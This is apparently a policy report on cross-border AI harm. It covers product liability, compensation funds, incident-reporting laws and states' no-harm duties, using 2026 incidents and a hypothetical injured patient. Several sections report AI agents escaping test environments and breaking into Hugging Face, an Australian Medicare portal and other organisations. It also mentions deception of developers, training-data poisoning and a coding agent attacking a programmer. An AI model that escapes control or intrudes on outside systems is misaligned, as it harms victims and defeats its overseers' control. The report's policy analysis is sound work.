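Under the withdrawn directive, an applicant rejected by a biased tool could have demanded records of how the provider tested the tool for bias. If those records showed that the provider had skipped a required test, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the rejection. Companies could also have used these rules, which would have covered any loss that national law compensates.

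*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability directive. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replies that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which do not yet apply. But the AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them, and a fine does not compensate victims. A stronger argument for Kokalari's side is that the directive would have changed only how victims prove fault, leaving the underlying national rules as different as before.

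The Product Liability Directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover an unreleased prototype that hurts someone. Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses this gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed debate to incidents in which AI agents reached external organisations during testing.

### Whether American courts treat a chatbot as a product

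Suppose Anna sues in California instead, and the judge keeps the case and applies California law. She would want the court to treat the model as a product, because most American states hold makers of defective products liable without proof of carelessness, a rule called strict liability. Courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

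The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claim of defective design proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling established that the chatbot is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read it as treating the chatbot as one because the alleged harm came from its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that the question remained open. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

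The next answers may come from California's courts, which in February 2026 grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. In separate suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

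Claimants can also win without settling whether software is a product. In March 2026 a Californian jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users, although the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. Anna could argue that the provider was careless, but she would have to prove what it should have done differently. European law has settled that software is a product, but the question remains open in America. American courts have nevertheless heard more of the disputes so far.

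### When nobody knows whose product did it

Anna knows which app she used, but other victims may not, especially if the harm appears years later and the companies have deleted their logs. American courts faced this problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer as teenagers or young adults. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and few daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

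In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed such a victim to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question. If a victim lost $1 million and sued companies with 40%, 25% and 10% of the market, they would owe $400,000, $250,000 and $100,000. The victim would not recover the remaining $250,000, because the court later ruled that no company had to cover another's share.

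Market-share liability is fair in the long run if every company's product is equally dangerous. A company with 40% of the market then causes about 40% of the cancers and pays for about 40% of them. In 1988, a California appeals court refused to extend the rule to asbestos because asbestos products varied too much in how harmful they were. Language models vary too, so market share alone would overcharge the makers of safer ones.

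But investigators can test models in a way that they could not test pills swallowed decades earlier. If company i has market share sᵢ and its model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction eᵢ of relevant questions, its fair share of the damages is

wᵢ = sᵢeᵢ / (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ).

Suppose one model has 60% of the market and gives dangerous answers to 1 in 1,000 such questions, while another has 40% and gives them to 4 in 1,000. The second model's developer should then pay 73% of the damages, rather than the 40% its market share alone would suggest. The calculation requires preserved copies of both models and a realistic set of questions, and it assumes that users ask both models the same things.

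Proportional liability deals with a different uncertainty, whether the product caused the illness at all. In the earlier example of 300 excess cases among 1,300, each patient would receive 23% of their loss. The company would pay the right total, but it would compensate 1,000 people it had not hurt and underpay the 300 it had. Such compromises can be unpopular. In 2006 Britain's highest court divided damages for mesothelioma among careless employers according to the risk each had created, so some victims received only part of their compensation because former employers had gone bankrupt. Parliament restored full compensation within months.

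### The nuclear model

Lawsuits are a slow way to compensate thousands of people in many countries, so Tran looks for alternatives in other fields. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator of a reactor pays for an accident whether or not it was careless. Under a rule called channelling, victims can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier was at fault. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear all the claims.

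In western Europe, according to Tran, the money comes in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from member states jointly. These figures match the current agreements, but only the first layer comes from the Paris Convention itself. The other two come from a supplementary convention signed in Brussels. The total of €1.5 billion is small compared with the cost of a major disaster. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation, roughly 40 times as much.

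The original Price-Anderson Act, the American law of 1957, provided insurance and a government guarantee but left the rules on liability to the states. Tran wrongly describes it as imposing strict liability on reactor operators. Congress moved towards strict liability in 1966, when it had operators give up their usual defences after serious accidents. The Paris Convention exempts damage directly due to armed conflict, although Tran reports that it has no such exemption. The 2004 amendments removed only the exemption for exceptional natural disasters. A similar convention for AI would have to settle whether a provider pays when a hostile state hijacks its agents.

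The nuclear model suits some AI risks well. When a company tests a dangerous prototype on its own computers, it is the only operator, and it chose to run the test. If its agents escape and damage other companies' systems, channelling all claims to the company would spare the victims a dispute over whether the prototype was a product. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

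The comparison does not hold for most other uses. A reactor has a licence and a fixed location, and an explosion is clearly an accident, whereas states would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. The nuclear conventions also have gaps in membership. Until the late 1980s, two separate sets of rules, the Paris and Vienna regimes, did not cover victims in each other's member states, and Tran notes that China's operators remain outside both. An AI convention without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading providers.

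### Vaccine funds and private insurance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up a no-fault compensation scheme for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from vaccines supplied through the COVAX programme. Victims did not have to sue a foreign manufacturer or show that it had done anything wrong, but those who accepted a payment gave up their right to sue. Tran points out that the scheme could reach people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts, where Anna's options would not exist. Donors initially financed it through a charge of ten cents a dose.

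A similar charge on AI would raise useful but limited sums. Ten cents a year for each of 800 million chatbot users would bring in $80 million, enough for 800 awards of $100,000. Deciding who qualifies would be harder. No-fault schemes still require a link between the product and the injury. That link is easier to assess for a vaccine, which is given on a known date and has a short list of known side effects. A fund for psychological harm from chatbots would have to assess thousands of conversations and an illness with many possible causes. A fund for people like Anna would be much easier to run.

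Tran objects mainly to using public money for such funds. Vaccination protects everyone, which justifies asking taxpayers to share its risks, but AI is mostly a commercial business. If governments paid for the damage, companies would keep the profits and have less reason to be careful. Charging AI providers instead would answer much of this objection, especially if those with worse safety records paid more. American nuclear reactor owners already do something similar. Most of the roughly $16 billion available after a serious accident would come from a pool to which every owner must contribute, so each has an interest in the others' safety.

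Private insurance uses no public money, and Tran notes that insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to cover losses from chatbot errors. But insurers rely on customers not all claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small AI firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. It pays an average of €10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, its payments will exceed €20 million less than once in 600 years. If a tenth of each firm's risk instead comes from one shared model, as in the earlier ten-service example, every firm will claim together about once in 1,000 years, and the insurer will owe €1 billion. It would need far more capital, a limit on its cover or a larger insurer willing to take the extreme losses.

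Motor insurance shows that private cover can work across borders. The Green Card system links national insurers' bureaus in Europe and some neighbouring countries. A person hit by a foreign car can claim from a bureau at home, which then recovers the money from the driver's insurer abroad. Anna would benefit from a similar system. But the Green Card system depends on number plates and compulsory insurance, and a copy of an open-weight model has no equivalent of either.

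### Provider or deployer

A compulsory insurance scheme or a channelling rule has to specify who pays. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes assigning regulatory duties according to control and foreseeability, and the same reasoning can apply to liability. The American provider controls the model's training and built-in safeguards, while the clinic decides which patients use the app and whether a doctor checks its advice.

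Channelling every claim to the provider would put the cost on the company that can repair a flaw for everyone and can best afford to pay. It would also save Anna from working out who supplied what. But if the provider paid for everything, the clinic would have less reason to check the app's schedules. The provider, which knows nothing about Anna, might respond by refusing to supply medical apps. Germany and Austria raised a related objection during the drafting of the Paris Convention, that channelling lets other careless parties escape liability.

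Channelling liability to the deployer would preserve the clinic's incentive to take care but wouldn't address the source of the problem. A flaw in the model might hurt patients at 500 clinics, none of which could correct it, and each would pay too little to make the flaw worth the provider's attention. Tran adds that many firms that use or adapt models are small companies in poorer countries and can't absorb large losses.

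It seems better to decide separately who pays the victim first and who bears the cost in the end. Anna should be able to claim from the company whose name is on the app, as she can under the directive. That company should then recover the money from the provider if the model caused the harm. To find out whether it did, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing whether it makes the same mistake. Suppose the app produces an unsafe schedule in 420 of 1,000 reruns. If the original model does so in 400, the fault lies mostly with the provider, but if it does so in only five, the fault lies mostly with the Estonian company's changes.

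The directive supports this arrangement only partly. It bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but it leaves claims between companies largely to national law. A large provider may therefore be able to cap its liability to business customers in its standard terms. If the cap were a year's fees of €12,000, the Estonian company might have to pay the other €288,000, even for a flaw it could not have corrected. The directive does let larger manufacturers agree not to claim money back from small software firms, but this mainly protects firms that supply them with components. In Anna's case, the small firm buys from the large one. Legislators could correct this by banning such caps for flaws in the original model.

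Small firms would still need insurance, and some developers would argue that the cost will slow useful innovation. At the risk assumed above, insurance would cost each firm at least €10,000 a year on average, which a ten-person company could probably afford. Without it, patients would bear the same cost less predictably. The objection is stronger when insurers can't estimate the risk and either charge far more or refuse cover, because a safe and helpful app might then never reach patients. Governments dealt with this problem in nuclear power by capping operators' liability, but the EU's directive forbids member states to do the same for defective products.

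None of this helps when the person responsible cannot be found, as when a gang in another country runs an altered open-weight model. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public money, for victims of defective products who have nobody left to sue. A levy on commercial AI providers could finance such a scheme, but careful companies would then pay for harm others caused.

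## Reporting incidents across borders

Anna knew about her injury at once and could name the app that caused it, but Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare portal only after 84 days. Incident reporting laws are meant to shorten such delays by requiring companies to tell a public authority what went wrong.

Makers of ordinary products have long had similar duties. In the United States, a medical device maker such as Abbott must tell the FDA within 30 days if one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Safety engineers call such an event a near miss, and the new AI laws mostly don't require companies to report them.

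### What companies must report now

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities instead, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but those rules do not apply until December 2027.

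The EU's Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) explains that a company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. After the first report, the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They include near misses only as background, when these form a pattern connected to a serious incident.

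Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers have signed the Code but that Meta has not. The Act places the same duty on Meta but sets no fixed number of days for meeting it.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law in the United States clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test. The main American rules are state laws. California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

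| Rule and recipient | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code; AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code; AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code; AI Office | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code; AI Office | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |
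| SB 53; California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53; police or another public safety authority | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 2027; New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code gives a company less time to report a power grid failure than a death. The shorter deadline makes sense if the aim is to limit damage, because a grid failure may still be spreading.

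California defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they have already caused harm such as bodily injury. Only a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injury, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

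### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the same intrusion under other laws, so an incident can be serious enough for a lawsuit even when the state doesn't require it to be reported.

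OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act required it to. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, since the intrusion killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Herbosch and Bastians conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but warn that the Act may not cover the next one. The Code, which OpenAI signed, is clearer because it names serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them.

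Neither the European nor the Californian rules would necessarily have led anyone to warn Australia. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach was serious enough to require a report under the Code, that report was due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But it would have gone to the European Commission. The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements.

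### The planned EU investigations

In October 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, which should show, among other things, whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The duties already applied in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging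 Face, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, which may give the companies' lawyers another argument.

Their main argument is likely to be the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

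The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial that a company conducts outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI's agents ended up in the real world, but OpenAI had planned to keep the test inside the laboratory.

On the Commission's side, Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code offers some support for this, because its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release (*Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper on the Act's exceptions, argues more generally that the Act can apply to more research than many researchers assume.

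The Act's wording seems to support an exemption for the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol would be much weaker if the company had already put that model on the European market. A reporting law that excludes testing would miss some of the best-documented incidents of 2026, so GovAI recommends that lawmakers explicitly include training, evaluation and internal use.

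### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues investigated whether reporting criteria detect the incidents they are meant for. They compared rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor applies in order to decide whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
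2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
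6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident that passes the right combination of these tests gets one of two labels. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response, and "alert" means that they should share a warning or offer support. The assessor discards the rest. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases:

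| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Targets in several countries |
| Users make sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe only when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | 1.5 million access tokens open to misuse |
| Conversations with chatbots cause psychological harm | Escalate | No single triggering event |
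| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school attacker | Discard | AI could have given a warning but was not a cause |
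| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Linked campaigns in several countries |
| A network of more than 280 websites plants Kremlin-aligned claims in training data | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time |

Five incidents called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. The criteria worked best when the harm was sudden and severe and AI's role was clear. However, the same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and other assessors might have disagreed. The study can therefore show where a rule fails, but not how often it would fail.

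The ricin case is the most debatable result. The team discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but confirmation may take months, and asking the main developers would take little time or effort. The study reflects the law as of April 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the study's third criterion, that intrusion would have required immediate escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

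### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues then identified four features of current laws that lead authorities to miss incidents. One is that companies often have to report an incident only after it has caused harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights or asked the model for help with a weapon, but cannot see what that person does next. The people who could see the harm do not know about the theft or request, and by the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

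The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations offer an alternative. They require countries to notify the organisation of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues based their third criterion on this rule. The EU's Code already takes a similar approach in part, because its deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches covers the theft of model weights, whether or not the thief has used them.

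Health rules also require governments to pass reports on. After a hospital tells its government about a smallpox patient, the government must tell the WHO. AI laws may require a company to report an incident to EU or California authorities, but they don't require those authorities to report it to anyone else.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes another way to report incidents before harm occurs. Before deploying a model, the developer would write down why it believes the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell the government. If a company had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have to report that they had done so even if they had not yet broken into anything. But a prototype that nobody plans to deploy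 might have no such document, so this proposal also needs to be extended to internal use.

### Judging the Grok images one at a time

Laws also assess each incident separately. In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. At the peak of about 6,700 images an hour, spending one minute on each image would have required 112 moderators working without a break. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on their severity scale, while the millions of images together would rate 4 or 5.

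That higher rating depends on judgement. When the team applied numerical descriptions of each level, the Grok case reached only level 3, though in several categories of harm. The scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity, and no rule for adding one category to another. Grouping the images is therefore necessary but not enough, because somebody also has to decide how much humiliation is as serious as a given number of injuries.

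Governments responded separately. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into X, the social network that offers it, and California's attorney general invoked state law. X restricted Grok's image editing in stages, and blocked some edits only where they were illegal. A woman's protection therefore depended partly on where the person making the image lived. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, called the Grok case "in every sense, an easy case", because no country's law protects sexual images of children. It concluded that the global response had still failed. The separate measures probably pushed X to act, but much more slowly than users could make images.

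Financial law offers a model for grouping incidents. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must add together computer failures that have the same root cause. If the failures together reach the threshold for a major incident, the bank must report them, even if each was minor. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI incidents that share a technical flaw, a dangerous capability or a similar setting.

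But DORA's rule applies to repeated failures at one bank. Suppose the same faulty model gives wrong answers to 5,000 customers at each of 40 banks. No bank reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 affected clients, although 200,000 customers are affected in total. To notice the pattern, a public body would have to combine reports from all 40 banks, and each report would have to name the underlying model. The same applies to the hospital, the insurer and the law office with the negation flaw. Gomez and colleagues accept that matching incidents across providers is difficult.

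### Thresholds that companies cannot apply

Some legal definitions are too vague for an engineer to use, and others set too high a threshold. To tell whether its model has breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company must list those obligations, then decide what would breach each one and how a breach would appear in its data. Few companies could do that within 15 days.

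California's numerical thresholds are easier to apply but exclude a wide range of incidents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall far below the thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption lasting more than 24 hours, a cost above €100,000, and effects in at least two EU countries. The country threshold is especially useful for cross-border harm. Neither the AI Act's definition of a serious incident nor SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on how many countries are affected, so a company may never have to find out how many were.

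### Tolerance limits for harm without a date

Reporting laws are built around events, but an ongoing condition, such as psychological harm from chatbots, has no event to report. If the rules treated this harm as a permanent incident, the alert would be constant and people would soon ignore it. Nobody would report the harm at all if the rules required a date.

Banks face a similar problem with card fraud, which happens every day. They track losses against a normal level and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI: agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and set the limits that trigger a report.

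OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the company had to report any month in which that share was at least 20% higher than the month before. With 800 million users, a jump to 0.084% would mean 112,000 more people a week and would trigger a report. A rise of 3% a month would never trigger one, even though the share would reach 0.1%, or about 800,000 people, after a year. A regulator would therefore need to compare each month with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous month. Gomez and colleagues' proposal covers both sudden spikes and sustained increases.

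A more serious weakness of a tolerance based only on change is that it treats the present level as normal, so a steady 560,000 people a week would never trigger a report. Banks can accept some fraud because they can repay customers, but repayment cannot undo a psychotic episode. The Bank of England's approach suits this case better because it requires a decision about what is intolerable.

The necessary data do not yet exist in a comparable form. OpenAI counted users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could seriously "disempower" a user, for instance by distorting the person's beliefs. It found fewer than one in 1,000, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. These measures overlap but cannot be added together, and both come from one-off studies. Until regulators agree on definitions, each company in effect chooses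 its own baseline.

### Sharing warnings between governments

Even with better national laws, each government would still have only the reports it receives. In a May 2026 report, The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, proposed six pillars of incident infrastructure spread over several countries. These would let governments, international bodies and leading AI companies detect, prepare for and respond to incidents together. The report starts from the claim that existing ways of sharing information about cross-border AI risks are "inadequate for effective governance", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. Caio Machado, who co-wrote the report, also worked on the Gomez study, so the two are not independent.

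In October, The Future Society said that governments most need the ability to detect and handle incidents at home and dedicated channels for warning other countries. Both were missing in the Medicare case, although a better channel could have saved only a few days unless OpenAI had also used it sooner.

Singapore's more modest proposal is a voluntary pilot, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested on 28 October 2026 at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. Wong argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and only then decide whether a larger scheme was workable. EconoTimes'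 *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that the hosts promised further expert talks but gave no timetable, and did not say that they had accepted the pilot.

The pilot would collect reports of incidents and near misses from governments, businesses and other users of AI. Most current information comes from developers, who see problems early but have the least reason to reveal them. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI did, which shows that reports from users and victims can add information. Such reports would not have helped in the Medicare case, where only OpenAI knew. Some harms are invisible to developers, users and victims alike. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that Russian influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems. Investigators found them through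 intelligence work and journalism.

### Too many reports

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so authorities that ask for reports of them may receive more than they can use. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. Under Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, each would call for immediate international escalation, including any that ended harmlessly within seconds. The criterion would need a minimum threshold, such as an agent reaching a system that the company does not own.

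The total would still be manageable if only the largest developers had to report. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have the strictest duties, and recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. If 15 providers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the office would receive 1,200 reports, or about 23 a week. A hundred people could read them all and investigate the worst. NASA handles around 100,000 confidential reports a year from American aviation. Reports from thousands of firms that use AI would need more sorting, which is a good reason for Singapore to start with categories.

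### Secrecy and the fear of liability

A detailed report can also help attackers, since an account of how agents escaped from one test environment may work as instructions for escaping from another. A government that learns of a software weakness may prefer to keep it secret so its own spies can use it. These are reasons to separate the warning from the description of how the attack worked. Services Australia needed to know exactly how the agent had entered its portal, while other health agencies needed only a warning to check similar systems. But when defenders need the technical details to protect themselves, somebody has to decide which countries to trust with them.

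Companies have reason to fear that a report will be used against them. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in a report can still help a regulator or a claimant. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, warns that companies that neglect the EU's reporting duties risk fines and civil claims. So a company may face legal trouble whether or not it reports, and it may be tempted to stay silent if nobody is likely to find out. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions and now face possible investigations. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

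Governments respond to the same incentive. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and many countries responded with travel bans. A state that hosts AI companies may expect similar treatment if it reports their failures.

GovAI suggests trying a "safe harbour", or limited legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Similarly, under American aviation rules, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection should probably cover fines for the reporting company but not claims by victims, since a company could otherwise avoid compensating them by reporting the incident. It should also not replace outside investigation. GovAI wants independent investigators to examine the most serious incidents and near misses, and wants companies to preserve the data those investigators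 would need.

### Countries without an AI office

Most countries have no equivalent of the AI Office, and some have few people who could understand a technical report or check its claims. A reporting scheme among willing, well-staffed governments could therefore leave out the places where a flawed medical chatbot would do the most harm. Voluntary membership makes this more likely, because members must also find staff to write reports.

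Australia's experience suggests that part of the gap would be easy to close. Even a rich country with experienced security agencies lost a day because OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs. The International Health Regulations require every country, however poor, to name a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. A public list of such contacts for AI incidents would not require countries to agree on definitions, thresholds or blame. It would direct warnings to people whose job is to read them, though a small country might still need help from abroad to act on one.

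## What states owe one another, and what they have agreed

When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, no AI treaty obliged the United States to prevent the intrusion or to warn Australia about it. Some international lawyers believe that states already have a duty to control the AI companies they host, because international law has long limited the harm that a country may let people on its territory do to other countries.

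### The no-harm rule

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to make sure the smelter stopped causing damage, even though it was privately owned.

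The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applied a similar rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. The court held Albania responsible because its government must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turned such rulings into general articles. The commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Under its articles, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states from dangerous activities on its territory, or at least to minimise the risk. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, which means the state must make a proper effort but does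 not have to guarantee success.

The argument about AI has five steps:

1. A state must not let people use its territory to cause significant harm in other states.
2. The development of advanced AI creates a foreseeable risk of such harm.
3. A state that hosts an activity with such a risk owes other states due diligence.
4. Due diligence includes regulating private companies.
5. States that host advanced AI companies must therefore regulate them now, even without an AI treaty.

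The easiest claim to defend is that the risk is foreseeable. The commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government cannot excuse itself by saying it underestimated the danger. It must also look for dangerous activities on its territory. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Those warnings also make it harder for a government to claim that nobody could have known. Since the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, further break-ins by AI agents have been plainly foreseeable.

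The articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. Repeated break-ins by escaped agents might fit the first category, and permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system might fit the second. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The Medicare breach probably did not meet even that threshold, since it seems to have done little direct damage. The harm would clearly have been significant if the agent had altered patients' prescriptions.

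### Whether the harm has to be physical

The commission limited its articles to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", mainly to keep out disputes about economic and social policy. The harm must follow from the nature of the activity and not from a later decision. In the commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war.

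By this reasoning, a company that publishes model weights does not cause the invoice fraud in the relevant sense, because the fraud depends on a criminal's decision. An agent that escapes from a test and disables a foreign hospital's ventilators is more like the accidental explosion, since no human decision comes between the escape and the injuries. But commands sent over a network are not much like smoke or flying debris, and a court might decide they lack the physical quality the articles require. If the agent only copies confidential files, there may be no physical consequence.

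Lawyers can rely on *Corfu Channel* instead, because the court's wording covered any act contrary to the rights of other states. But that rule concerns what a state knowingly allows, and OpenAI itself took up to eight weeks to recognise the Medicare breach. States also disagree about whether the rule binds them online. In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

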